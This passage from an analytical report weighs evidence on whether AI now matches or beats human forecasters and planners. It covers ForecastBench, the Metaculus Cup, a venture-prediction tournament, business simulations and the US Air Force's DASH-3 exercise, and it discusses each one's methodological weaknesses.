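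A very simple rule does nearly as well as the best model. Of the 30 projects, 13 were physical products and 17 were apps, websites or other software. Ranking every physical product above all the software, with ties within each group, would have given a correlation of 0.63. The same rule scores 0.58 on the later projects. Such a rule is easy to find in hindsight, but the second result suggests it wasn't a fluke. The models may have won largely because they knew what kinds of product attract money on crowdfunding sites. That knowledge is useful, but it is quite different from foreseeing how a rival will respond to a price cut.

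Smelser (2026), in *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, reports that Csaszar himself doesn't claim AI has had its "chess moment" in strategy. Nobody knows who the best human strategist is, whereas chess had an undisputed champion, Kasparov, for AI to beat.

### Adding human judgement to the model's

Csaszar and colleagues also averaged human and AI rankings. The best investor and the best model together scored 0.67, less than the model scored alone. They call this an "augmentation trap", in which a human check on a better machine makes the result worse.

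The trap depends on how similar the two rankings are. If two forecasters' scores have correlations r and s with the outcome, and c with each other, their average has a correlation of about

R = (r + s) / √(2 + 2c).

With r = 0.74 and s = 0.45, a c of 0.58 gives the study's 0.67. If c had been 0.2, the average would have scored 0.77 and beaten the model. A weaker forecaster can therefore improve a stronger one's forecasts if it makes different mistakes. In this tournament, correlations between the investors and the top models ranged from about 0.2 to 0.58.

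Averaging finished rankings also differs from letting people work with an AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) summarises analyses by the forecasting website Metaculus and other research. It cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved forecasting accuracy by 24 to 28 per cent. Csaszar and colleagues cite another experiment in which using a language model changed how people thought about strategic decisions but didn't necessarily make their predictions more accurate. Neither result shows whether a person with a good assistant would beat the best AI working alone, which a test of the dominance claim would need to show.

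### Matching the superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI with superforecasters on an ongoing test called ForecastBench. Half of the questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from regularly published figures such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market questions", taken from websites where people bet on events or publish forecasts.

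Superforecasters outperformed AI models for a long time. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, their Brier score in October 2025 was 0.081, against 0.101 for GPT-4.5 (lower is better). In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, Lu (2025) found that on 464 Metaculus questions the best models seemed to beat the general crowd but did significantly worse than superforecasters. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reports that after ForecastBench opened to outside developers, their systems took second and third place behind the superforecasters.

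In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably become as accurate as superforecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranks a system from the start-up Cassi AI first among them. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41 per cent of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15 per cent. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't prove it, and the institute says they fit parity better than a lead for AI.

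Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results. The institute considers market questions a better test of judgement, because dataset questions depend more on looking up figures and working out how often something has happened in the past, which language models are especially good at.

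The main weakness is that the superforecasters last made forecasts for the test in 2024, so they and the newest systems have answered different questions. Suppose the superforecasters scored 0.08 on questions where a simple reference forecast scored 0.16, and an AI later scores 0.08 on questions where the reference forecast scores 0.12. The scores are equal, but the superforecasters improved on the reference forecast by twice as much. The institute tries to adjust ForecastBench scores for such differences in difficulty, but accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

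Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result. But the objection is good, because testing the forecast claim requires a comparison with teams.

### Copying the market

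Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems mostly repeat market prices. ForecastBench gives entrants the current price on market questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked this by comparing each entrant with the market price it had received. Of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in August 2026, 442 did worse than the price, so a program that copied the price would have beaten them. After allowing for the number of forecasters tested, Dominus found none that had clearly beaten the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Their parity on market questions may therefore mean that both are about as good as the market.

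This matters for strategy because a firm's most important questions usually have no market price. For example, nobody takes bets on whether the coffee firm's rival will leave if the firm cuts its price by a fifth. An AI that relies on market prices would forecast such questions less well. The dataset questions show that AI systems can also forecast well without market prices, but only where long records exist.

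Good Judgment prefers a test by the *Financial Times* on interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve. An AI system did about as well as the market, and Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, they were certain of a rate cut, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s per cent. The Fed did cut rates, but the superforecasters' advantage was tiny. A forecast of 92 per cent has a Brier score of 0.0064 when the event happens, against 0 for a forecast of 100 per cent. It would take many such decisions to show that the superforecasters were better rather than slightly bolder.

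### The first AI win in the Metaculus Cup

Metaculus runs a forecasting contest, the Metaculus Cup, several times a year. An AI won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AI systems also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Hundreds of entrants forecast matters such as the price of Brent crude oil and whether a US state or EU country would restrict data centres. Jeffrey Liang, a man in Texas, built the winning system alone and says he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

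The size of the field makes the win look more impressive than it is. In the summer 2025 cup, one of Metaculus's own AI systems came 37th of 551, in the top 7 per cent. But only 51 entrants answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and the AI came 37th among those too. The 500 who answered fewer all finished below it and were easy to beat. An AI that never misses a question has an advantage here that isn't foresight. In another tournament, one developer's AI lost about 150 points by missing ten questions.

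The scoring also rewards speed, because entrants earn the most points by being closest to the truth for longest. Suppose a question stays open for 120 days and important news arrives on day 60. An AI and a person both say 50 per cent before they see the news and 90 per cent afterwards, and the event happens. The AI reads the news at once, while the person reads it a week later. Their average Brier scores over the 120 days are 0.130 and 0.144. The difference of 0.014 comes entirely from the week's delay, and it is more than half of GPT-4.5's gap to the superforecasters in 2025.

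Wider reading also helps the AI systems. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes how Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. People could do this too, but it would take them much longer. He considers the AI systems' recent wins closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head contests. The wins show that AI forecasters are useful, but the people and AI systems weren't limited to the same information, which the forecast claim requires.

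Many top forecasters already use AI for research, so the human entrants weren't working unaided either. The cup therefore comes slightly closer to testing the dominance claim than a contest against unaided people would. Without a record of who used which tools, it is impossible to say how much closer.

Some developers have also bet on their systems' forecasts. The start-up FutureSearch gained 6 per cent on a $100,000 portfolio between June and September. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in the history of the betting site Kalshi. A profit is better evidence than a high place in an open contest, because the bettor has to beat the market price. But a gambler who staked everything on each of 16 fair coin tosses would have one chance in 65,536 of turning $35 into $2.3 million. Some of the people with the best returns on a popular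 site will therefore have been very lucky, and FutureSearch's smaller gain over one summer could also be luck.

### Have the sceptics lost?

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. The new results have not refuted that prediction. ForecastBench shows AI catching up with superforecasters but not surpassing them, and the people who enter the Metaculus Cup aren't necessarily the best forecasters in the world. Both tests also mix geopolitics with other subjects, such as prices and sport.

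Metaculus has run a stricter comparison, in which a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best AI systems answered the same new questions. The professionals won all four quarterly rounds. In the table, a score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the AI team did worse.

| Quarter | AI team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
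| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

The professionals' lead seems to grow, but the intervals overlap so much that this could be chance. The last round also predates all the current models. In May 2026 individual AI systems were still behind the professionals on Metaculus's continuing leaderboard.

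The gap may soon close. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake the professionals by the middle of 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures had pointed to parity on ForecastBench in November 2026, but the institute announced in July that AI had already reached it. If a single AI beat a team of professionals on a few hundred new geopolitical questions, that would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

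Cost also matters, even if AI and human forecasts are equally accurate. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars. A firm that could afford human forecasts for only a few possible plans could get AI forecasts for thousands.

### Questions about the distant future and about actions

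Most of this evidence covers short periods. Questions in the Metaculus Cup last up to about four months. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions have resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons. The July announcement doesn't separate the results by lead time, so readers can't tell from it whether AI does worse relative to people on longer-range questions. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people are still better than AI at forecasting over periods of years. But good AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this rigorously.

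The questions also differ from those a planner asks. An ordinary forecasting question is whether the coffee firm's rival will leave the market this year. The firm needs to know how likely the rival is to leave if the firm cuts its price, and how likely if it doesn't. Forecasters call these *conditional* questions. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts consulted for the post expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on such questions.

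Even a correct answer to a conditional question can mislead a planner if the answer reflects only an association, as in the example of the 200 towns. An AI could therefore match superforecasters on every question in ForecastBench and still be unable to determine which action to recommend.

### Running simulated companies

Business simulations test decisions as well as forecasts. In 2024 *Harvard Business Review* described an experiment in which GPT-4o played the chief executive of a simulated car company. It did better than the human players on most measures, but it handled sudden shocks badly and the simulated board dismissed it sooner. Allen and McDonald (2026) also tested language models in a business simulation. According to a summary by Csaszar and colleagues, the models outperformed human decision-makers in simplified strategic situations with well-defined payoffs.

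These experiments come closer to testing the plan claim than the forecasting contests do, because the player has to choose actions and deal with the results. A simulation can also cover years of business in an afternoon. But the simulated market follows fixed rules, as board games and Freeciv do. If the program makes a rival leave the market when its cash falls below $20 million, a player who discovers this can cut prices until the rival leaves and then raise them again. A real rival might borrow more money, find a partner or keep competing out of pride.

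### Military planning in DASH-3

The US Air Force tested AI planning in a series of exercises called DASH. For the third, in September 2025, six companies and an Air Force team supplied software, and military staff from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. The task was to devise "courses of action", sequences of steps that carry out a commander's aims, such as planning an airstrike or protecting a disabled ship. Henley's official account in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives these results.

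| Planner | Time | Viable and tactically valid plans |
|---|---|---|
| Best software | under a minute | 97% |
| People | about 19 minutes | 48% |

Henley doesn't say who decided which plans were viable. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) says only that the Air Force evaluated them. Neither article says whether the judges knew which plans came from software, or how many plans they judged. If the people had produced only 25 plans, for example, the margin of error on their 48 per cent would be about 20 percentage points either way. The 97 per cent is also the result for the best of several tools, while the human figure seems to be an average.

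The exercise was designed to be hard for people. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed it, told Breaking Defense that the organisers wanted the staff outside their usual training and under pressure. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. The participants had about 20 pages of unfamiliar documents to read beforehand, and often forgot or misremembered details. The software did not have this problem, and the company behind the best tool had carefully converted the documents into a form it could use.

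A human team with more time, the documents at hand and a specialist in each field might have done much better than 48 per cent. An earlier exercise, DASH-2, supports this suspicion. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software there was only about as accurate as people, though it produced 30 times as many options. Breaking Defense (2025) reported at the time that some of the AI's plans wouldn't have worked. The software may have improved between the exercises, but the problems may also have become harder for the people.

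DASH-3 is still good evidence that software can quickly produce workable plans from a prepared set of facts, which would matter a great deal in battle. But "viable" is a minimum standard, and a plan that allows enough fuel and time may still lose to a clever enemy. The percentages apply to proposals, not to the results of carrying them out, and proposing a course of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing a plan that can be carried out. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

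### The comparisons side by side

The table includes the main comparisons with people outside board and card games.

| Test | Claim | Horizon | Human standard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture tournament (Csaszar and colleagues) | Forecast | Up to four weeks | 346 managers and three investors | Only 30 outcomes, and a simple rule does nearly as well as the best model |
| ForecastBench (Forecasting Research Institute) | Forecast | Mostly short so far | Superforecasters working largely alone in 2024 | People and new AI systems answered different questions |
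| Metaculus quarterly rounds (*AI forecasting in 2026*) | Forecast | Short | A team of professional forecasters | The last round was in mid-2025 |
| Metaculus Cup (Hindustan Times) | Forecast | Up to about four months | Anyone who entered | Speed and persistence earn points as well as accuracy |
| Business simulations (Allen and McDonald) | Plan | Simulated time | Human decision-makers | The program's rules determine what succeeds |
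| DASH-3 (Henley) | Plan, but only the proposal | One simulated operation | Military staff facing unfamiliar problems | Unnamed judges, and no results from carrying out the plans |

None of these tests compares AI with a trained human team on forecasts several years ahead, or gives an AI and a strong human team the same budget and lets both carry out their plans in a real organisation. METR's test of expenditure horizons compared people and AI with the same amount of money, but only on a short project with results that were quick to check. The dominance claim has the least evidence, since none of the tests compares an AI strategist with people who use AI only for shorter tasks.
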